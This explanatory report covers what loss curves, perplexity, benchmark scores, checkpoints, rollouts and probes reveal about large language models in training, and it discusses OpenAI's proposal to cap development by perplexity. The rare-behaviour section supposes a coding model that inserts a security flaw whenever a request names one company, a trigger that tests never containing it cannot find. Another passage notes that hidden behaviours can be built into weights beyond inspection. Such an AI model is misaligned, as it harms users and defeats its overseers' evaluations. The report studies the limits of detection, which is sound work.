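# What loss curves and benchmark scores show about a large model in training, and what they miss

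## What is recorded while a model is trained

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. The training software repeatedly gives the model a batch of text or tasks, measures how far the output falls short by some criterion, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the shortfall. Training a large model takes weeks on hundreds or thousands of processors. Nobody can read everything the model produces in that time, so developers follow the run on a dashboard of curves, most of which show averages. They also save copies of the model, samples of its output and logs of what they changed during the run.

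### One run from start to finish

Most developers publish too little for an outsider to follow a run stage by stage, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released the data, code, intermediate copies and training logs for its Olmo 3 models. The larger model has 32 billion weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that about 56 days passed between the start of its training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. Many commercial models are far larger but go through roughly the same stages.

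Pretraining came first. Together with two short stages that continued it on selected and longer texts, it took about 47 of the 56 days. The model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, academic papers, code and encyclopedia text, and at each token it had to predict the next. Each weight update used a batch of about 8 million tokens, so there were roughly 650,000 to 700,000 updates. The main curve at this stage is the training loss, the model's average prediction error on the tokens in each batch. Developers also track the loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reuses the held-out set from the Olmo 3 run and lists its contents as 18,523 documents from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit, books and code.

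The dashboard usually also shows the gradient norm. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, giving how steeply the loss on the current batch would change if that weight moved. The norm is the length of this list taken as a vector, so it condenses 32 billion numbers into one. A sudden jump in the norm often accompanies instability. Engineers also monitor the machines. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how that company trained the 3-billion-weight model SmolLM3, gives an expected speed of 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second. The team treated any lasting departure from that range as a sign of trouble, and also logged processor temperatures and memory use.

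At longer intervals, the developer tests a copy of the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions scored automatically. *How2Everything* (2026) did this for Olmo 2, the previous generation, after it had been trained, using a test built from how-to procedures. The 7-billion-weight version scored 0.09 at update 9,000 and 10.43 at the end of pretraining, after 928,646 updates. Its score rose to 22.29 after midtraining, the continuation on selected text, and to 27.36 after the later stages. The 1-billion-weight version rose from 1.59 to 6.39 in midtraining and then fell to 5.96.

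Post-training, which turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions, took up the remaining nine days or so of the Olmo 3 run. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on worked answers that include reasoning, from a set of about 2.25 million, and the dashboard looks much as before. *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's blog post, lists training loss, validation loss (another name for held-out loss) and gradient norm as what a common monitoring tool displays by default for such runs. Ettinger and colleagues ran this stage with four different learning rates (the learning rate scales each step of the weights). The model they carried forward is a weighted average of two of the resulting models, so it has no loss curve of its own.

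The next stage was preference tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The loss measures how much more strongly the model favors the better answer than it did at the start of the stage. It can't be compared with the loss from earlier stages, even where both have the same label on the dashboard.

In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model attempts tasks, and a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. For Olmo 3, a math answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, code has to pass test cases, and a separate language model grades open conversation from 0 to 1. During this stage, developers track the mean reward, usually with a curve for each kind of task. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, all these curves rose, instruction-following most steadily and code most slowly, while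 the average output length first fell and then grew. Its benchmark scores rose less consistently. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it scored 77.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 75.9 after preference tuning and 88.2 after reinforcement learning. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American math competition, it scored 69.6, 74.6 and 71.6 after the same three stages.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

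For a text of *T* tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum, and an unlikely one adds a lot. Take the text "The cat sat down" and suppose that the model gives its four tokens the probabilities 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The negative logarithms are 2.08, 1.39, 1.39 and 0.69, which sum to 5.55, and the loss is a quarter of that, 1.39.

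Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here *e* to the power 1.39, or about 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is the loss measured on held-out text.

Both quantities are averages per token, and the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. Taylor and McCoy measured how much this affects comparisons between models. Llama 3's tokenizer cuts the standard test text WikiText-2 into 288,768 tokens, while Mixtral's cuts it into 328,704, or 13.8 percent more. Smaller tokens are easier to predict on average, so a model that uses them can have a lower perplexity without being better at predicting the text. When Taylor and McCoy divided Mixtral 8x7B's total loss by Llama 3's token count, its perplexity rose from 4.10 to 4.99, or 21.6 percent.

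The usual remedy is to divide by something that the tokenizer cannot alter, the number of bytes *B* in the text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{T}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Dividing by ln 2 converts the loss from natural-logarithm units into bits. "The cat sat down" has 16 bytes and 4 tokens, so a loss of 1.39 becomes 4/16 × 2, or 0.5 bits per byte. (The probabilities in the example are generous. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest in training compact language models, gives 1.2244 for the contest's baseline.)

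Converting loss per token to bits per byte can reverse the ranking of two models. *Parameter Golf* cites one tokenizer with a vocabulary of 1,024 pieces that covers about 2.4 bytes per token, and another with 8,192 pieces that covers about 3.7. Suppose a model with the small vocabulary has a loss of 2.0 and a model with the large one has a loss of 2.8. Their perplexities are 7.4 and 16.4, so the first looks far better. But they need 1.20 and 1.09 bits per byte, so the second model encodes the same text in fewer bits.

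Many papers describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes this. The result still depends on how many tokens the tokenizer makes from each byte and how many bits the model spends on each token with that tokenizer. The objection seems right, so a difference in bits per byte is between two pairs of model and tokenizer, and the formula alone is not enough to attribute it to the models. Within a single run, the tokenizer normally stays fixed and the problem does not arise.

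Ettinger and colleagues also used bits per byte to choose between sets of training data. Small models score at chance on many math, code and multiple-choice tests, so their scores don't help with this choice. The team instead computed the small models' bits per byte on the correct answers, which can improve well before a model gets any question right.

### Checkpoints and rollouts

A loss curve is only a list of numbers, so a researcher who later wants to measure something that wasn't measured during training needs the model as it was then. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment of training. A checkpoint from which training can resume also holds the state of the optimizer, chiefly running averages of past gradients that help set the next step for each weight. At two bytes per weight, a 32-billion-weight model fills 64 gigabytes even without the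 optimizer state, so storage limits how often a developer saves a checkpoint.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun of the later stages of Olmo 2 1B, starting from the weights and optimizer state at the end of pretraining. The rerun saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, every 500 in preference tuning and every 200 steps in reinforcement learning. Midtraining ran for 23,852 updates, so it produced about two dozen checkpoints. Anything that appeared and disappeared between two checkpoints would show up only in the logs of individual updates, if at all.

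Reinforcement learning produces a second kind of record, the rollout. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, its answer and any actions it took, such as running code. The rollouts of Olmo 3's reasoning models could be up to about 32,000 tokens long, and Ettinger and colleagues report a mean of 14,628. Generating rollouts takes most of the training time. In one representative run, a training step took 1,000 seconds, of which updating the weights took 125.

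To compute an update, the algorithm makes several rollouts for the same prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward. Suppose three rollouts in a group of eight solve a math problem. The mean is 0.375, so each success counts as +0.625 and each failure as −0.375, and the update makes the text of the successes more likely and the text of the failures less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the software drops the group. With a reward based only on the final answer, a correct answer has the same effect on the weights whether it came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess. A person or program has to examine the rollout itself to tell which it was.

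### Activations and probes

The model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer between the input token and the prediction. The small model that Hugging Face used for test runs has 16 layers and represents each token at each layer by 2,048 numbers. The model's weights stay fixed while it processes an input, but its activations differ from one input to the next and are lost unless someone records them.

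A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from activations. The simplest kind is linear. Say that a researcher wants to know whether a model internally separates true statements from false ones. She collects several hundred statements and labels each as true or false. She runs them through the model and records, for each, the activation vector *h* at one chosen layer, often at the last token. Then she fits a direction *w* and an offset *b* so that the score

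$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The model's own weights do not change at any point. To score a new statement she records its activations at the same layer and applies the same formula.

If each activation had two numbers instead of 2,048, with *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, a new statement with *h* = (2, −1) would give a sum of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and a score of 0.82, so the probe would class the statement as probably true. The researcher checks the probe on labeled statements that she left out of the fit. Even a good result doesn't show what the probe is detecting, since it could be using any feature that separates the two sets, such as length or topic.

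To follow a property through training, a researcher repeats the recording with the same inputs at each checkpoint. She often has to refit the probe as well, because the direction that represents the property can shift as the weights change. Other internal measurements need no labels. For instance, calculating the distance between the weights of two checkpoints requires only the two checkpoint files.

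### Three levels of observation

These records fall into three levels, which differ in cost and in who gets to see them.

Averages over outputs take the least extra computation to record. The training loss takes almost none, because the software has to compute it anyway to update the weights, and the mean reward is a by-product in the same way. Benchmarks take more, especially for reasoning models, which give long answers. In Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, 36 hours of training led to about 12 hours of evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. The developer's staff see all these curves during the run, while outsiders usually get a table of final benchmark scores and perhaps a plot of the loss.

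Individual outputs are the answers, reasoning texts and actions behind the averages. Reinforcement learning already produces them as part of training, but reading them takes time. A rollout of 14,628 tokens is about 11,000 words of English, which takes a quick reader three quarters of an hour, and a run produces a great many rollouts. Teams therefore read samples or have another model read the outputs. Ettinger and colleagues asked each candidate checkpoint a set of informal questions, which they call "vibe tests", before choosing one. Hugging Face needed to read individual outputs when it tried reinforcement learning on the mode of SmolLM3 that is meant to answer without long reasoning. Mean reward and answer length both rose. When the team read the answers, they found that the model had begun to write long chains of reasoning, much as it does in its other mode, though no prompt had asked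 for that. Developers normally keep the rollouts from training to themselves. Outsiders can collect new outputs by querying the finished model, but often can't see the full reasoning text.

Internal signals come from activations, weights or weight updates. The gradient norm is an internal signal too, although it appears on the dashboard next to the loss. Storing everything is impractical. The activations from all 16 layers of Hugging Face's small test model, over a text as long as Olmo 3's mean rollout, would take up nearly a gigabyte, while the text itself would take up perhaps 60 kilobytes. Researchers instead record one layer or a few tokens, or keep only the probe's score, which takes a modest amount of computing. Labeled examples and people to check the results are harder to find. The developer can take these measurements at any time during the run. Anyone can take them on a model with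 public weights, though for most such models only the final checkpoint is available, but someone who can only query a model cannot take them.

Developers, customers and regulators want to know different things about a training run. They may ask whether the run is stable, whether the model has improved since last week, whether it can solve competition math, whether it earned its reward by doing the tasks, or whether it has acquired a habit that would surface only in rare circumstances. This report examines which claims about a training run each of these levels can support.

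## What an average can and cannot show, by calculation

Some limits of loss curves and test scores follow from arithmetic alone, and anyone can check them without training a model.

### A rare skill in the loss

Suppose that during pretraining a model learns something that helps it predict one token in 100,000, such as the right dosage unit after a drug's name, and its loss on those tokens falls by 3 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). This raises the probability of the right token about 20-fold, for instance from 4 to 80 percent. The average loss over all tokens falls by 3/100,000, or 0.00003 nats.

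The training loss also varies from batch to batch, because some batches contain harder text. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of σ, the average over *n* independent tokens has a sampling noise of σ/√*n*. A σ of 2.5 nats is a plausible assumption. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for models of several sizes. Most of the losses were close to zero, and tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 7 nats) made up most of the average. With σ at 2.5, a batch of 4 million tokens has a noise of 2.5/2,000, or 0.00125, which is about 40 times the shift. Averaging about 1,700 batches would reduce the noise to the size of the shift, but over that many updates the loss would also have fallen for other reasons.

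Developers can deal with the noise by measuring the loss on a fixed held-out set. Every checkpoint is tested on the same tokens, so the effect of drawing easy or hard text cancels when one checkpoint's loss is subtracted from another's. If only the loss on the dosage tokens had changed, and the set contained them at their usual rate, the held-out loss would fall by 0.00003 and the software would report the drop correctly. Such sets can be large. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, used one of 838 million tokens, which would contain about 8,400 dosage tokens at that rate.

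The model's other predictions also change during training. If the held-out loss falls by 0.01 between two checkpoints, the dosage skill's 0.00003 is 0.3 percent of the fall, and the total doesn't show which part came from the skill. A rise of 0.003 percent in the probability of every correct token would lower the loss by the same amount. Comparing the run with a second one that never learned the skill doesn't help much either, because two runs of the same recipe differ by more than 0.00003. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on three separately drawn pools of a billion tokens, under several settings. The standard deviation of the held-out loss across the pools ranged from 0.00021 to 0.00318, so even the smallest was seven times the skill's effect.

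A developer who suspects that the model has learned dosage units can collect 1,000 dosage-unit tokens and measure the loss on those alone. That loss would fall by 3 nats, with noise of about 0.08 nats. The weakness of the overall average therefore matters only for skills that nobody thought to measure separately.

### Error bars on test scores

A benchmark score is an average too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. For answers marked right or wrong, a score of *p* on *n* questions then has the standard error

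$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. A score of 80 percent on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points and a margin of 3.5, so the interval runs from 76.5 to 83.5. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. If two checkpoints both score around 80 percent and an analyst compares only their totals, they have to differ by about 5 points before the difference stands out from chance.

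Miller recommends comparing them question by question instead. Two checkpoints of one run tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels, as it does with a fixed held-out text. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much this can matter on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. He compared the training curves of two models that started from the same checkpoint, and one was ahead at every step. Every step used the same 500 tasks, so the wiggles in the curves reflect only variation in the models' answers, not the luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. When Wang redrew the tasks at random and compared totals, the order of the two models often reversed. Comparing them task by task gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold. When he also averaged each task's result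 over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference reached 3.5 standard errors.

The simple formula often underestimates the standard error. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60 percent too small.

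None of these error bars includes the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating one fine-tuning recipe and changing only the random seed, which set some of the starting weights and the order of the data. The variation between runs was roughly twice the usual margin of 3.4 points for the test's 1,000 questions. Two recipes that are each run once can therefore score several points apart even when neither is better.

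### Rare behavior and missing triggers

If a behavior occurs with probability *q* in each independent trial, the chance of not seeing it in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 trials, the chance of missing it in 1,000 trials is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. An evaluator needs about 3,000 trials to reduce that to 5 percent. An evaluator who sees no cases in 1,000 trials can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3 in 1,000. If the rate is one in 1,000 conversations, a product that handles a million conversations a day would produce 1,000 cases a day.

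This calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the prompts the model will receive in use. Many behaviors depend on a trigger, and then *q* is how often the trigger appears in the test multiplied by how often the model shows the behavior when the trigger is present. For example, a coding model might insert a security flaw whenever a request names a certain company. If one test prompt in a million names the company, 3 million prompts will probably be enough to find the flaw. If the prompts come from a source that never names it, *q* is zero and the chance of missing the flaw is 1ⁿ, which stays at 1 however many prompts are added from that source.

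Error bars don't reveal this flaw, because they apply only to the population from which the questions were drawn. A model with the flaw and one without it could get the same score with the same narrow interval. The held-out loss doesn't reveal the flaw either if the held-out text lacks the trigger.

### How abrupt gains add up to a smooth curve

It is tempting to read a smooth loss curve as gradual learning. Michaud and colleagues showed that it need not be. Their model of training assumes that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, such as a single fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most often useful ones first. The *k*-th quantum helps on a share of the text proportional to *k* to the power −(α + 1), where α is a positive constant. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss from *b*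 to *a* on the text where it helps. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where ζ, the Riemann zeta function, only makes the shares add up to one. As *n* grows this is a smooth power law, the shape that researchers observe when they train larger models on more data. Each quantum still arrives all at once, but the later ones are so rare that their steps disappear into the curve.

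The team tested the idea on a toy task with 500 subtasks. For each subtask, a small network had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. With α at 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about 35 percent of the inputs and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so mastering the hundredth subtask lowers the average by about 0.0004. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, and the average over all 500 declined smoothly.

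The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, a public series that ranges from 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but more typically it improved at several sizes. They suggest that tokens of the second kind draw on many quanta, but concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because there was only one run at each size.

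Later theoretical work has kept part of the idea. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but in its model a network learns the subtasks gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also treats skills as discrete. It points out that for one setting of the skill frequencies the quanta model predicts no gain at all from a larger network, contrary to observation. So the quantization model establishes that a smooth average is compatible with abrupt learning underneath, and whether language models actually learn this way is an open question. (Researchers have observed some abrupt changes in the checkpoints of real models, which a later section takes up.)

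### Pass-or-fail scores and apparent jumps

The opposite error is to read a jump in a benchmark score as a jump in the model. In the early 2020s several papers reported "emergent abilities", tasks on which small models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produced most of these jumps. If an answer has *L* tokens, the model gets each right with probability *p*, and the grader accepts only a perfect answer, then the score is about *p* to the power *L*. For an answer of 20 tokens:

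| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily while the score climbs from 12 to 82 percent. At *p* = 0.70 the chance of a perfect answer is 0.08 percent, so the model would most likely score zero on a test of 500 questions, even though it gets 14 of the 20 tokens right on average. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't, but the approximation reproduced the shape of the published curves.

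They tested the argument on models of the GPT-3 family, which seemed to learn four-digit addition suddenly. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict score but used many more test problems, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both pass-or-fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which the same effect arises wherever a test applies a threshold to a continuous quantity.

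Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps are impossible, and others have since argued that some still appear when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests of intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams with three scores: accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. All three scores began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level, even though the last two are continuous. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to one of the measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used to count jumps in BIG-Bench, which divides the total gain by the size of a typical step. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get a value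 of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence even though the last step is a jump of 70 percentage points.

The choice of metric probably explains many of the reported jumps, but not all of them. A continuous score also doesn't show whether the model learned gradually or abruptly, because it is usually an average over many questions. If the model learned each question abruptly but at different times, the Brier score would still fall smoothly, for the same reason the loss did in the toy task. To tell the difference, a researcher has to follow single questions or tokens through closely spaced checkpoints, ideally over several runs.

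### Perplexity as a way to choose between models

Developers often use held-out loss or perplexity to decide which checkpoint to keep. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that a model can have near-perfect log-perplexity on an input it gets wrong. They use a simple task, copying a string of zeros and ones.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

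- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design of language models, and it encodes the positions of tokens in a way that meets a technical condition called compactness. Most common methods meet it.
- It always outputs the token it considers most probable.
- There is an endless string of bits of which the model can copy every opening stretch, however long, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, with γ below one half.
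- The model never gives any bit a probability of exactly zero, so the loss on a single bit has an upper limit.

Under these assumptions, for every long enough stretch of that string, there is another string of the same length that the model fails to copy. The model's log-perplexity on this second string is at most slightly above −ln(1 − γ). If the model is certain of the first string (γ = 0), its log-perplexity on the strings it fails to copy approaches zero as they get longer.

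The proof uses an earlier result by Pasten and colleagues that such a model gives almost the same output for two long inputs if they differ in a small enough fraction of their positions. If we flip one bit in a long enough string that the model copies correctly, the model still outputs the original string, so its copy is wrong at the flipped bit. The loss on that bit may be large, but averaging over the whole string dilutes it, just as averaging over many inputs dilutes the loss on a rare skill. If the model gives the flipped bit a probability of one in a million, the loss there is 13.8 nats, which adds only 0.0014 nats to the average over a string of 10,000 bits.

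Veličković and colleagues checked the prediction on a small model trained to copy and on Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a string of zeros and the same string with a one at the end. As the strings grew longer, their log-perplexities converged, but the probability of correctly copying the string ending in one collapsed. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the line or of its turn too early.

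A second part of the paper concerns confidence. Consider yes-or-no questions and a model that is right on a share *a* of them and always gives its chosen answer the probability 1 − γ. Its log-perplexity is

$$-a\ln(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\ln\gamma$$

A model with 80 percent accuracy and 80 percent confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.50. One with 85 percent accuracy and 99 percent confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.70, so choosing the model with lower perplexity would mean rejecting the more accurate one. At 99 percent confidence, a model would need about 89 percent accuracy to match the first model's 0.50. Log-perplexity can also improve when accuracy falls. A model with 90 percent accuracy and 60 percent confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.55, while one with 78 percent accuracy and 80 percent confidence has 0.53.

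To see how often this happens in practice, the team trained a Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to predict whether each contained an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 updates. On new strings of similar length, lower log-perplexity almost always went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities.

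The theorem proves much less about ordinary text than the paper's title might suggest. It guarantees that some bad input exists, but not that such inputs are common in books or code, or that a developer who compares checkpoints by average loss on a large, varied held-out set will usually choose the wrong one. The formula for confidence assumes that a model is equally sure of every answer, which no real model is. Perplexity penalizes the overconfident model for a real fault, its misleading probabilities, though a user who sees only the answers may not care. The result on longer strings matters more in practice, because developers want their models to handle inputs unlike those in training, and in that experiment perplexity did not predict accuracy on such inputs.

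### Many models with the same loss

The loss reduces billions of weights to one number, so many different models share any given value. Suppose two copies of one checkpoint are trained a little further, and one improves by 3 nats on drug dosages while the other improves by 3 nats on equally common tokens in lock-picking instructions. If nothing else changes, their held-out losses are identical. Measurements in the next section show that real models with equal loss can also differ in ability. White-box access, which lets an evaluator inspect and modify the weights and activations, can distinguish models with the same loss. However, theoretical results show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some kinds of network can be built with a hidden behavior that no feasible inspection of the weights would find.

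## How well loss predicts ability across models

Developers routinely treat a lower loss as a sign of a more capable model, although models with equal losses can differ. How well the evidence supports this depends on what they use the loss to predict. The evidence is fairly good for ranking base models (models at the end of pretraining, before any post-training). It is mixed for forecasting a specific ability, such as solving competition problems, in a model that nobody has built yet. It is thin for predicting how a model will behave, for instance whether it will do a task honestly.

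### OpenAI's case for loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the strongest public case for loss in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. He describes pretraining as training a compressor. A compression program can use a model's predictions to assign shorter codes to tokens to which the model gave a high probability, so a lower loss lets it store the text in fewer bits. In Pachocki's account, pretraining creates a model's abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring them out, which developers call elicitation. If he is right, the base model's loss measures progress in the stage of training that creates those abilities.

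He supported the argument with figures that AI companies usually keep secret. OpenAI compares its models on the same held-out data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this data as a fixed snapshot of company code. The table gives his log-perplexities and two conversions of them. The typical probability, *e* to the power −*L*, is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

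| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 | Results on open mathematics problems |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | 0.98–1.01 | Unknown |

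Between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced new mathematics, the typical probability rose by only ten percentage points. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki says that the model with a typical probability of about 0.76 began to answer long-standing questions one after another.

The loss on a fixed text remains usable for longer than a benchmark does. A test that suited GPT-2 or GPT-3 was largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and developers would have learned nothing about GPT-2 from most current tests. Loss also falls when methods improve, not only when computing power increases. Tenobrus, an employee of the evaluation organization METR writing in a personal capacity, considered loss a better basis for limits than computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems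 to come from using computing power more efficiently.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone might be a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expects that AI systems could help find fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, perhaps faster than safety work can keep up. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date.

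He also conceded four weaknesses, which Mint quotes:

- Laboratories use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made outside pretraining. Above all, reasoning step by step before answering greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.
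- Nobody knows the floor, the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor because some of the text is unpredictable.

The unknown floor makes it hard to say how large a given improvement is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 percent of the remaining avoidable loss if the floor for OpenAI's test data is 0.60, but only 13 percent if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki thinks progress in the loss will appear to slow near the floor, while smaller gains correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, equal steps on his graph don't represent equal gains in ability.

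### Ranking base models

Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion weights, provided early support for ranking models by perplexity. Checkpoints of different sizes with the same perplexity were making most of their progress on a similar subset of tokens. Perplexity also strongly predicted how well a checkpoint did on 74 multiple-choice BIG-Bench tasks when the prompt contained worked examples, regardless of the checkpoint's size. It predicted the models' behavior better than model size or training computation did. However, the models all had the same tokenizer and much the same training data, and comparisons between companies lack those controls.

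Microsoft soon supplied one such comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected replies to Pachocki in his newsletter thezvi, quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test data. Suleyman said this was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft's model uses OpenAI's tokenizer.

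A developer or regulator might want such a number because it is available before anyone can test the finished product. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), which calls the model in the example MAI-Base-2, reported in October that it had 2.8 trillion weights and that Microsoft had pretrained it in 38 days on 16,000 processors. Post-training was still under way, but the loss already allowed a comparison with a rival's base model.

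Suleyman called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test data a special case. Other laboratories would need different test data, and they might have to report bits per byte because their tokenizers differ. Mowshowitz suggests an easier first step, with each company publishing how perplexity changes within its own family of models, even if outsiders can't compare the families.

Even if the models shared a tokenizer, the comparison would still depend on the text chosen. MAI-2 Base and GPT-5.6 Sol's base model predict OpenAI's code about equally well, but they could differ on medicine or Portuguese. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures how well a model fits each of 546 domains of English and code, so that researchers don't have to assume that perplexity on one kind of text carries over to the rest.

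Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI progress, worried that measuring loss on code had affected the shape of OpenAI's curve. Recent models train with more emphasis on code. If a company doubles the share of code in its training data, the loss on code will probably fall faster than the loss on other text, and a graph based on code will overstate general improvement. This matters because OpenAI's curve steepened sharply in 2026. Pachocki attributes the steepening mainly to long-term research and investment in computing. He says that OpenAI uses the code figures because it relies on them most, and concedes that code is a poor proxy for the general ability of models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

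Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artifact but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data of this kind. He also mentions a concern about the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed from one with about 100,000 pieces to one with about 200,000 when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The graph may not correct for this change. If the new tokenizer cut OpenAI's code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that encoded that code in the same number of bits as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91.

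An uncorrected change of tokenizer would therefore hide some of the progress after GPT-4, and a growing share of code in the training data would exaggerate the progress in later models. Together, these errors would make the curve look flatter in the middle and steeper at the end. OpenAI could easily correct both by running the same models on several kinds of text and reporting bits per byte for each.

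### Gains that leave the loss unchanged

Base models can rank differently from the products that companies build from them. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in log-perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. The base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3. His conclusion depends on log-perplexity having really stayed flat, and a change of tokenizer could account for part of the flatness. Even so, GPT-5.2 can do a great deal that GPT-4 could not, and comparing only their losses would have missed most of that difference.

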